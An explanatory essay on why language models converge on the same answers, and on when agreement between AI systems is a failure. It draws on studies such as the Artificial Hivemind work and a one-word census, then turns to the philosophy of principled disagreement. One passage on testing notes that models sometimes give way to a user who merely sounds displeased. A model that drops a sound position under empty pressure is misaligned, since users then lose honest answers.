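# Tasks in which agreement between AI systems is a failure

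## What it means for AI systems to converge on one answer

Convergence is the tendency of several AI systems, or several runs of one system, to give the same answer, even if the wording differs. Users want convergence on arithmetic and factual questions. Other requests have many good answers, or are useful only if the replies differ, and researchers have begun to measure how often language models converge on those too.

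Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to name a tree in one word, eight times each. Hundreds of familiar trees would have been valid answers, but 95 percent of the answers were oak. Hammer made up the same share of the answers for tools, and rose made up 92 percent of those for flowers. When Parikh told the models to pick a word, with no category, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

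### From probabilities to an answer

A language model generates its reply to the question about trees piece by piece rather than retrieving a stored one. Lecture slides from Stanford University describe this process in two steps. First, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts again. A model therefore has, in effect, a probability distribution over whole answers to any prompt. For example, oak might have a probability of 60 percent, maple 30 percent and pine 10 percent. Each request returns only one answer drawn from this distribution, so it takes many requests to estimate the proportions.

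Temperature is a number that adjusts the probabilities before the software draws a token, as the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the invented tree figures become 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at T = 2 they become 47, 33 and 19 percent. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token. Oak remains the most likely at every setting, but its lead shrinks as the temperature rises.

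Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability, so it would exclude pine. Min-p sampling at 0.1 discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Users of commercial models often have no control over sampling. Parikh repeated the census at a requested temperature of 0, which should have removed nearly all variation between runs, but the answers from 47 of the 105 services varied as much as before.

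Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's probability is concentrated on one or a few answers even though others are as good. The mode of a distribution is its most common value.

### The stages of training

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. The training procedure takes passages from a vast collection of writing, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely. Because a base model continues text rather than answering requests, it may follow "Name a tree" with nine more quiz questions.

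Everything after that is post-training. Developers usually start by collecting requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models, and training the base model further on these pairs. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The model learns to answer the question and stop, and it also picks up the tone and recurring phrases of the examples.

In preference training, people, or an AI model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a separate reward model to score answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Researchers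 disagree about at which stage of training answers narrow. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the tendency is already present in the base model.

### Same words and same ideas

Counting identical answers is easy when each is one word long. Two paragraphs can make the same point without sharing a sentence, and for these most researchers turn to embeddings. An embedding model is a separate network that converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y:

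cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means that the texts are mostly unrelated. To describe a whole batch of answers, researchers average the value over all pairs.

A single embedding similarity score mostly measures content, and only broadly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers with a similarity of 0.852 that human readers rated 3 out of 5 for shared meaning and 1 out of 5 for shared form. The paper compares 18 recent models on 25 measures, each scaled so that 1 means two different models are as alike as two runs of the same model, and 0 means they are as unlike as answers picked at random. Embedding similarity scored 0.905, a standard measure of overlap in wording scored 0.341, and similarity in the stock phrases that open a reply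 scored 0.115. The paper concludes that models "say similar things in different words". A reader who notices that one assistant is chatty and another uses many bullet points could easily miss how similar their content is.

Within-model repetition occurs when one model gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked, and between-model sameness occurs when different models, often from different developers, give nearly the same answer. A user who encounters only within-model repetition can get variety by opening a second assistant, but between-model sameness removes that option.

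### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured both on a large scale, and its title has become the usual nickname for the effect. The paper received a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The team extracted 26,070 open-ended queries, meaning those with several valid answers, from a public archive of real chatbot conversations. Examples include requests for a joke about electric vehicles and for three instrumental songs to suit a rainy night.

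To test convergence, the team had more than 70 models answer 100 of these queries 50 times each. Most of the models were released in 2024 or early 2025, and the team described 25 in detail, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. At temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some of the most similar pairs came from rival companies. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

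Raising the temperature to 2.0, with min-p sampling at 0.1, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61 percent were above 0.8. Min-p excludes some of the unlikely tokens that a high temperature makes more probable, so this is not quite a test of temperature alone. Rewording the query also had little effect. In a side experiment with 42 models, answers to one wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to paraphrases of it.

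Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though they share a developer. In the best-known example, the overlap was in content. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the 1,250 answers, which fell into two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

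Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. The original paper compared it with pairs of answers to unrelated queries, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, and almost any texts on the same topic will score higher than that. (Jiang and colleagues call those pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.) The critics instead took pairs from the original answers that respond to the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them passed 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from sharing a query, but not all of it, since the original same-query pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

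The claim that the metaphors form two groups held up less well. The answers contain one dominant metaphor and some rare ones, which hardly makes the models look more inventive. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90 percent of the answers from 43 of the original models, and weaving in about 3 percent. In 750 new answers from 15 newer models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the river's share was 80.5 percent. The river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team had human answers for comparison.

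*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares the similarity of models' replies with that of people's replies. It uses 390 prompts in 13 languages, each answered by about three volunteers and by 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Replies from two different people had an average similarity of 0.657, replies from two different models 0.750, and two replies from the same model 0.857. Different models' replies were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque.

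The table shows these results together. All three teams used the same embedding model but different prompts and language models, so small gaps between rows from different papers mean little.

| Two answers compared | Cosine similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | about 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas (from models) | 0.70–0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
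| Same prompt, different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model twice | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

The human baseline makes it hard to attribute the similarity between models to the prompt, though the gap is moderate, at 0.093. Length may also affect the comparison, because the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers. Davey and colleagues found that cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the result for within-model repetition, but they didn't run that check on similarity between models.

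### The One-Word Census

Parikh's census avoided the dispute over embeddings by asking for one-word answers, which can be checked for an exact match after some tidying of plurals and spelling. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 prompts. The October version covers 105 models and 96 prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a tree". The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from Gemini 2.5 to 3.8, and also include Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and others. Apart from the July runs, Parikh collected the answers in September and early October.

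Each model gets a score for how far its answers depart from everyone else's. The measure is surprisal, and for an answer *a* in one category it is

s(a) = −log₂ [ (n + 1) / (N + V) ]

where n is the number of times the other models gave *a*, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of distinct answers in the category. The added 1 keeps an answer that nobody else gave from having infinite surprisal. Roughly, an answer that makes up half of the field scores 1 bit, one that makes up a quarter scores 2, and each further bit halves the share again. A model's score is the average over all its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 1.00 bits, and Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, the highest, 5.30.

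In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer took at least 80 percent of the total. The leading answer took 58 percent in the median category. Answers were most divided on virtue, where honesty led with 23 percent. The 87 models from major labs, which include the assistants most people use, tended to agree more than the 18 small, community-tuned and search models, so the second group seems to lower the overall figures. The leading answer had an average share of 64 percent in the first group and 56 percent in the second. "Serendipity" took 49 percent of the first group's free choices and 28 percent of the second's.

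Models that avoid the most common answer mostly give the same second choice. Mustard made up 91 percent of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95 percent of the inventor answers other than Edison. When Parikh asked the 44 models in the earlier version for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan together made up 78 percent of the answers.

The one-word format does not fully explain the convergence. Without that instruction, oak still came first in 95 percent of replies, though the favourite changed for categories of famous people, with Van Gogh replacing Picasso. The models also do not simply choose the most common word. Among the words given as answers, the leading one was the most common in general use in only 14 of the 96 categories.

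People have favourites too. Psychologists have recorded which members of a category people name first, at least for one narrow group, American undergraduates. The models were more concentrated than the students in 18 of 20 shared categories, with the leading answer averaging 69 percent of model answers and 36 percent of the students' first answers. Oak was the first tree named by 31 percent of students. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 percent of them, but it appeared only 3 times in 828 model answers. The main exception was country, where two thirds of the students named their own. The comparison is loose because the students were listing as many examples as they could, around 2004, and each model counts eight times. The gap does not shrink when each model counts once, which is possible in 14 of the categories (75 percent against 34).

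Whether models are growing more alike depends on what one measures. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, each with models that other companies released around the same time. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers (1 minus the cosine) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Hivemind queries, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026 and found that each model repeated itself more, while different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, many of which concern wording and layout. In the census, Parikh found no general trend once he compared models of similar size.

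Nobody is worse off for hearing "oak", but a person who asks three assistants the same question is, as Parikh remarks, sampling three times from almost the same distribution. This is harmless if they want to know the capital of Peru. It matters more if they want three forecasts to average, because averaging doesn't remove errors the models share. It also matters more if they want three critical readings of a manuscript, or some idea of how differently people judge a moral question.

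## How to tell when agreement is a failure

Whether agreement does harm depends on what people do with the answers. Suppose a company asks an AI system for three product ideas, can afford to try all three, and needs only one success. Idea A has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, ideas B and C have 40 percent each, and each idea succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the system returns A three times, the company has a 50 percent chance of a success. If it returns A, B and C, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18 percent, which leaves an 82 percent chance of at least one success. The company is better off with three different ideas, even though B and C are each less likely to succeed than A.

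The same comparison works as a general test. Take a panel of k answers to one request, and let V be the value of the whole panel for the purpose it serves. Let a* be the answer that is worth most on its own. Convergence is a failure when

V(a*, a*, …, a*) < V(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

for some k different answers, none of them individually better than a*. Without that last condition, the test would also pick out cases in which a system overlooked a better answer, which is an ordinary mistake and has nothing to do with variety.

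The result depends heavily on V. If the company launches just one of the three ideas, chosen at random, three copies of A give it a 50 percent chance of success and the mixed panel only 43. The mixed panel also helps only if B or C can succeed when A fails. If they are variations on A that fail whenever A fails, the 82 percent drops to 50, however different the three ideas sound.

### Four ways in which variety pays

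Variety can improve a panel of answers only when the value of one answer depends on which others are in the panel. If a panel's value were the sum of its members' values, k copies of the best answer would always be the best panel. An answer's value can depend on the others in at least four ways.

| Use of the answers | Value of the panel | Cost of identical answers | Would a perfect system remove the need for variety? |
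|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, as with forecasts | How close the average is to the truth | Errors in opposite directions no longer cancel | Yes |
| Pooling, as with criticisms of a manuscript | How many separate findings the panel contains | Every copy after the first adds nothing | Yes |
| Matching a population's spread of views | How close the panel is to the reference distribution | The whole panel holds one view | No |
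| Offering a range, as in brainstorming | How many good, distinct options there are | The range shrinks to one option | No |

Answers that are individually worse can have a more accurate average. A forecast that is 4 points too high is more accurate than either of two others that miss by 5, but if one of those is too high and the other too low, their average is exact.

The usual mathematical model of pooling is a submodular function, which has diminishing returns. *Complement Submodular Information Measures for Balanced and Robust Data Selection* (2026) states the condition. If a set S lies inside a larger set T, and e is an item in neither, then

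f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T)

so a new item adds at least as much to the small set as to the large one. An exact copy of something already in the set adds nothing. Some findings behave differently and are worth more together than apart. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which the question is whether two random bits differ. Either bit alone is useless, both together settle the matter, and two copies of the same bit are still useless.

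Averaging forecasts and pooling reviews use variety to get closer to the truth. A perfect forecaster has no errors to cancel, and a reviewer who finds every flaw leaves nothing for a colleague to add. Better systems should therefore reduce the need for disagreement in these tasks, though not necessarily with every improvement. Variety would still be needed in representing opinions and writing stories, however accurate systems became, because people will continue to hold different views and ten copies of an excellent story give a reader only one story.

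### Brainstorming

*NoveltyBench*, a benchmark from 2025, turns the value of a list into a formula. The benchmark puts each request to a model ten times, and a classifier groups the answers that are equivalent for the user. Only the first answer in each group earns credit. As *NoveltyBench* (2025) defines it, the score is

U = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

where uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and p, set at 0.8, stands for the user's patience in reading on. Ten copies of a perfect answer score 2.24. Ten different answers of quality 3 score 3, so the formula prefers mediocre variety to perfect repetition. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, gave about two distinct answers in ten and scored 2.67.

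Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, describe variety in brainstorming as a means of finding better ideas rather than an end in itself. A company that wants one new product profits only from the best idea on its list. The expected quality of that best idea rises with the number of ideas, their average quality and the spread in their quality. A company that could foresee the market would need only one idea. Searching for a single best idea therefore belongs with averaging and pooling, as does the toy company example above. Variety is a goal in itself when people will use many of the ideas, for instance when different businesses need different slogans.

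Their experiment compared 200 product ideas from MBA students with 200 from the original March 2023 version of GPT-4. The students came up with theirs in 2021, before chatbots were common, when asked for a physical product that college students could buy for $50 or less. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40 percent for the students' ideas, 46 percent for GPT-4's, and 49 percent for GPT-4's when it had first seen six successful ideas from earlier classes. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 top-rated ideas. Its ideas were also much more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas.

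GPT-4's narrower pool of ideas did better on these ratings than the human pool. This is compatible with the panel test, which compares copies of the best answer with the best available mix, because a mix of weaker ideas can do worse than those copies. The human ideas least like anything GPT-4 proposed tended to be less popular. However, the count of top ideas may overstate GPT-4's advantage, because the raters scored each idea separately and two near-copies of a popular product count twice.

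### Where the variety has to be

A panel can be several points within one answer, several answers from one model, answers from several models, or the answers that different users receive. A voter trying to understand a dispute over the retirement age needs one answer that includes the main positions. Someone using a model to simulate a survey needs variety across that model's answers, and someone seeking a second opinion needs variety across models.

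Pluralism within a response can replace diversity between responses. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) draws this distinction. If every voter gets the answer that 60 percent of people favour a policy and 40 percent oppose it, nothing is lost by the answers being identical, because each one describes the whole spread of opinion. If every voter gets the advice to favour the policy, the minority view is left out. Even a balanced overview falls short if everyone gets the same one when they wanted a range of essays to read.

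Terwiesch and colleagues pooled 25 ideas from each of four models by different developers. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity. The mixed pool scored 0.763, close to the students' 0.773, while the four models scored between 0.682 and 0.756 on their own. The pool was only slightly more diverse than the most diverse single model, but a company that didn't know which model that was would have gained more from mixing them.

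Failures across users are the hardest to notice, because each user sees one good answer and has no reason to complain. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises several experiments with this pattern. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, stories that people wrote with AI help were rated more creative than unaided ones but resembled each other more. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates that diversity falls by an average of 0.86 standard deviations when people work with AI, though this estimate rests on only six observations. The size of the effect varies widely. In an extreme case reported in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), only 6 percent of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, compared with 100 percent of the human ones.

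Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, model the cost to each user. They treat ideas like roads, which lose value as more people use them. Let Δ be the amount by which the average similarity between two of a model's outputs exceeds that between two people's, with similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. If X other people use the model, and standing out is worth γ to a writer, the expected loss is

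C = γ(1 − e^(−XΔ))

The only user of a model loses nothing, but the loss approaches γ as more people adopt the model. A person should use the model only if it improves their own work by more than C.

The two researchers compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with people on short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. All three models were more repetitive than people on all three tasks. GPT-5.4's slogans had the highest Δ, 0.331. By the formula, this implies a loss of 28 percent of γ with one other user and 96 percent with ten, but nobody observed these losses in practice. The measured gap between models and people also depends on what counts as the same idea. On the object task, Claude's answers were 31 percent as diverse as people's by embedding similarity, but 72 percent as diverse when answers were compared only by their underlying use.

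A shared source can do harm even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one person each. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining name on its list. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every buyer. If both firms buy it, the one that chooses second gets the second name on the shared list. If they rank separately, the firm that chooses second often still gets its own first choice, and when the two independent lists disagree about the top candidate, a firm's first choice is on average better than its second.

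Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that leaves two firms worse off if both buy it. Each firm does better to buy it whatever the other does, but both would hire better people on average if neither did. This is the panel test with k = 2, since two copies of the best ranking are worth less than two different rankings that are individually worse. The problem disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough, because a perfect ranking has the two best candidates at the top. The maximum loss depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

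### Two ways of sorting tasks

The panel test needs a value for V, which few people could write down for an ordinary request. Two papers offer something closer to a checklist. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) sorts requests into eight categories. For each category, it specifies which differences between two answers a user would find meaningful, which it calls "functional diversity".

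| Category | Example | Meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | Another random option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method |
| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution strategy |
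| Encyclopaedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

To check the scheme, 22 people judged whether the answers in 105 pairs from GPT-4o were meaningfully different. Half saw the definition for the relevant category and half saw only a general one. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so the categories seem to capture distinctions people already make. When language models applied the category definitions, their verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary.

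The study is small, with 15 pairs in each of seven categories, and it left out mathematical problems because the annotators lacked the training. The annotators agreed least about creative writing. More importantly, they judged whether two answers differed, not whether they wanted them to differ. The results support the last column of the table, but they don't show in which categories users would prefer variety.

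Dhingra sorts by goal instead, and distinguishes four contexts:

- In the epistemic context the goal is factual accuracy, so variation counts as error.
- In the safety context the goal is reliable behaviour, and a refusal that gives way when the user rewords the request is a defect.
- In the interactional context the goal is usefulness to the user, which often calls for novelty.
- In the societal context the goal is fair representation, and sameness can erase minorities.

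One request can involve several of these goals. Dhingra's example is a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses should be the same every time, while the suggested treatments should range across medicines, therapy and other options. Jain and colleagues' categories are easier to apply automatically, because software can assign a prompt to a category and look up the relevant difference. Dhingra's contexts suit mixed requests better, but the paper provides no measure of variety and doesn't resolve conflicts between goals.

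Both schemes fit poorly when a question has one correct answer that nobody can yet be sure of. "Will this bill pass by June?" would fall into Jain and colleagues' first category and Dhingra's epistemic context, where variation is unwelcome. Yet someone who plans to average five forecasts needs them to differ. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. They are writing about the people who label data and test AI systems, and argue that people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and share fewer errors. They expect this diversity to help most when a task is complex or uncertain, and much less when it is routine.

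### Hard cases

The number 196 has nine divisors, and any other answer makes a panel worse, but the methods can vary. One student lists the divisors, and another factorises 196 into 2² × 7² and multiplies (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). If a teacher wants to show a class both methods, two answers that both list the divisors are a failure. Different methods also help someone who isn't sure of the result because, as Fazelpour and Fleisher point out, a conclusion that people reach by different routes has stronger support.

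Patients with the same needs should all receive the same correct drug dose, because variety would put some of them in danger. But variety between models is useful while a pharmacist is checking the dose, since asking a second model to check the first helps little if both make the same mistake.

In law, consistency can be valuable in itself. Suppose 12 and 14 months are equally defensible sentences for an offence. If two defendants with identical records did the same thing, giving both 12 months is better than giving one of them 14, because unequal treatment is itself an injustice. Different arguments are still useful before a court settles the rule.

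Convergence is not always a failure when a question has several good answers. When a new country chooses which side of the road to drive on, left and right are equally good, but having some drivers on each side is deadly. A model that always recommends the left shows mode collapse, but it passes the panel test because a panel with mixed recommendations would be worth no more.

The public can disagree about a settled fact. Suppose that a third of a country's adults reject evolution. A model should still give the scientific answer every time a student asks where humans came from. But if a pollster asks the same model to imitate the country's adults, about a third of its replies should reject evolution.

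Whether advice is good for one user can depend on how many others receive it. A chatbot can recommend the same Mother's Day candle to a million people with little harm, because few mothers will ever know, but if it recommends the same quiet beach to a million people, the beach will stop being quiet if many of them go. Even where variety across users is useful, a person who asks twice may reasonably expect consistent advice, as Dhingra notes of personalised conversations. Advice should therefore vary with people and their situations rather than randomly from one request to the next.

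### Whose purpose counts

One objection is that whether agreement counts as a failure depends on whose purpose defines V. A business may want its chatbot to give every customer the same approved reply, while some customers would like a choice. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a context, and that the people with a stake in a system should say which differences matter to them. A sceptic could add that anyone who likes variety can define V to include it, as *NoveltyBench* arguably does, and then find failures everywhere.

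Whether agreement is a failure does depend on the purpose of the task, but once somebody has stated the purpose, the rest is a factual question. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should give every advertiser the same slogan can still agree that the slogan is worth less to an advertiser whose rivals have it too. The sceptic's worry is a reason to ask for evidence of a loss that somebody would recognise, such as a worse forecast or a flaw that every reviewer missed. Agreement across users can be a failure by the users' own standards, even if nobody values variety for its own sake. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms that share a hiring algorithm can both end up hiring worse candidates.

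When a business and its customers have conflicting purposes, the same agreement between AI systems can be a success for the business and a failure for its customers. The panel test can't resolve that conflict, so somebody still has to decide whom the system should serve. On moral and cultural questions, that decision is often part of the disagreement.

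## Principled disagreement and noise

Even when a task calls for different answers, some differences are worthless. Suppose a coastal town asks five advisers whether to build a sea wall. Ann and Ben disagree because Ann trusts a century of tide measurements and Ben gives more weight to climate models. Carla accepts either forecast but would rather move the houses and keep the beach. Dev opposes the wall because he thinks it would cost £100 million, when the builder has quoted £10 million. Ed says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, with no new information.

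Ann, Ben and Carla are in principled disagreement, which rests on a difference in evidence, method, starting assumptions or values that the task allows. Dev is unaware of a fact. Ed's answers are noise, which is variation in judgements that no reason supports and that the judge would not defend. The task limits which differences count as principled. If the town had asked only which option would flood the fewest houses, Carla's love of the beach would be irrelevant.

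### Three questions for the advisers

The town can sort its advisers with three tests: whether the adviser holds the same position when asked again, whether the adviser can give a reason for it, and whether that reason still supports the position after someone corrects the factual errors. Ed fails the first test. Dev passes the first two but changes his mind when he sees the builder's quote. Ann, Ben and Carla pass all three.

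With a language model, asking again means opening a new conversation, rewording the request and listing the options in another order. If one model recommends the wall in 60 runs out of 100, the split may be noise, or different runs may start from different but defensible assumptions, such as how much the beach matters. The tester can check by stating the assumption in the prompt. If nearly all runs reject the wall when the prompt puts the beach first, and nearly all accept it when the prompt puts the houses first, the model was switching between two coherent positions. If the runs still split 60 to 40 under both prompts, the importance of the beach doesn't explain the split. If no other stated assumption explains it either, the split is probably noise.

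A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any position, so giving a reason is weak evidence that the position depends on it. A better test is to change the facts behind the reason. If a model opposes a seawall because it would harm the beach, the tester can add that a storm has already washed the beach away. If the model's answer stays the same, it probably never depended on the beach.

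The question about corrections is easy to misapply, because a stubborn judge will keep any position. The tester should check whether the judge's reasons still hold once the facts are corrected. Models can also make the opposite mistake and give way to a user who merely sounds displeased. The tester should therefore try both a real correction and an objection that contains no new information, which a principled position should survive.

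Passing these tests doesn't entitle a view to equal space. False balance means giving a refuted view as much space as a well-supported one. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Scientific opinion was nowhere near evenly divided. A panel of AI systems with one advocate for every position would repeat this mistake, even if each advocate argued well.

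### Whether good reasoners should agree

A sceptic may doubt that principled disagreement about facts exists at all. If two competent advisers have read everything relevant, it is hard to see how both could be right to give different odds of a flood. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The reasoners have the same evidence.
2. That evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in the claim.
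3. Each reasoner responds rationally, by adopting the degree of belief that the evidence supports.

They will therefore agree. If the premises held for AI systems, any disagreement between models on a factual question would mean that at least one of them had made an error. The models could still disagree about values, just as Carla can accept Ann's odds exactly and still prefer the beach.

The obvious objection to the first premise is that people rarely have all the same evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that jurors who hear the same trial have gathered different evidence over their lives, which may affect what each should believe about the suspect. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, accepts that this explains some disagreements but doubts that it explains all of them. Palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs have read much the same papers.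 If small differences in life experience counted as relevant evidence, she argues, it would be hard to say why a palaeontologist knows more about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio.

Two language models given the same flood report still have different relevant evidence if one was trained on engineering studies that the other was not. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a panel of models may have less private evidence than a panel of engineers with different careers.

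### One rational answer or several

The second premise is called the uniqueness thesis. Its denial, permissivism, holds that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational response. Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) with a thought experiment about two pills, which Schoenfield discusses at length. One pill makes you believe a claim and the other makes you believe its opposite. If the evidence permits both beliefs, then taking a pill at random leads to a rational belief, just as studying the evidence does. The pill therefore seems as good a way to form an opinion, yet nobody who wanted the truth would choose it.

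Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by different standards, and that several sets of standards can be reasonable. Having standards involves thinking that they tend to lead to the truth. A random pill may give someone a belief that conflicts with their standards, or new standards that they currently trust less, so they have good reason to study the evidence instead. She also finds it implausible that rationality could fix an exact number for every claim. If uniqueness is true, there must be some number of black ravens, perhaps 28, at which it first becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black.

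White's side can draw replies from two papers. In *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, Simpson (2017) is sympathetic to an appeal to standards but argues that Schoenfield's version leaves the choice between beliefs arbitrary. In *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) argue that uniqueness best explains why it is worthwhile to call one another rational or irrational. On their account, if everyone reasons by the same rules, people can rely on each other's conclusions without repeating the work.

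In Bayesian terms, the difference might come from people's prior probabilities, the ones they held before seeing the evidence. Suppose Ben thinks it 50 percent likely that the town's flood risk is rising, and Ann thinks it 20 percent likely. They read a study whose result is four times as probable if the risk is rising as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by four. Ben's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 percent, and Ann's go from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 percent. Both updated correctly, so their whole disagreement comes from their priors. Kelly (2011) notes in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that for Uniqueness to hold, only one set of priors can be rational, a requirement most Bayesians think too strict.

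The gap shrinks as evidence accumulates. After five independent studies of the same strength, Ben's probability is 99.9 percent and Ann's is 99.6 percent. Reasonable differences in starting assumptions stop mattering much once the evidence is strong enough, so a permissivist can still object to false balance.

Kelly has also proposed, without fully endorsing it, that reasonable people may differ in how they balance two goals, believing truths and avoiding errors. In a case based on his, two people with the same evidence about an election give the Democrat a 70 and a 60 percent chance, because the second is more anxious to avoid error. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, argues that this doesn't work for degrees of belief. A simple penalty for inaccuracy shows the problem. If a forecaster states probability x, let the penalty be (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if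 it doesn't. For someone whose evidence supports a probability of p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

which is smallest when x = p. Other penalties punish confident mistakes more or less harshly, but all the ones that theorists usually accept share this property. A cautious forecaster and a bold one who both start from 70 percent should both report 70. Differences in priors are therefore a more secure basis for permissivism than differences in goals.

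Most permissivists defend interpersonal permissivism, the view that different people can rationally hold different attitudes on the same evidence. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, separate this from the claim that one person may hold either of two attitudes. The second claim faces the further objection that it would let someone switch between attitudes at will with no new evidence. On the interpersonal view, two models with different but reasonable standards may both be rational when they disagree. The view does not defend one model that changes its answer between identical requests, unless the runs adopt different standards.

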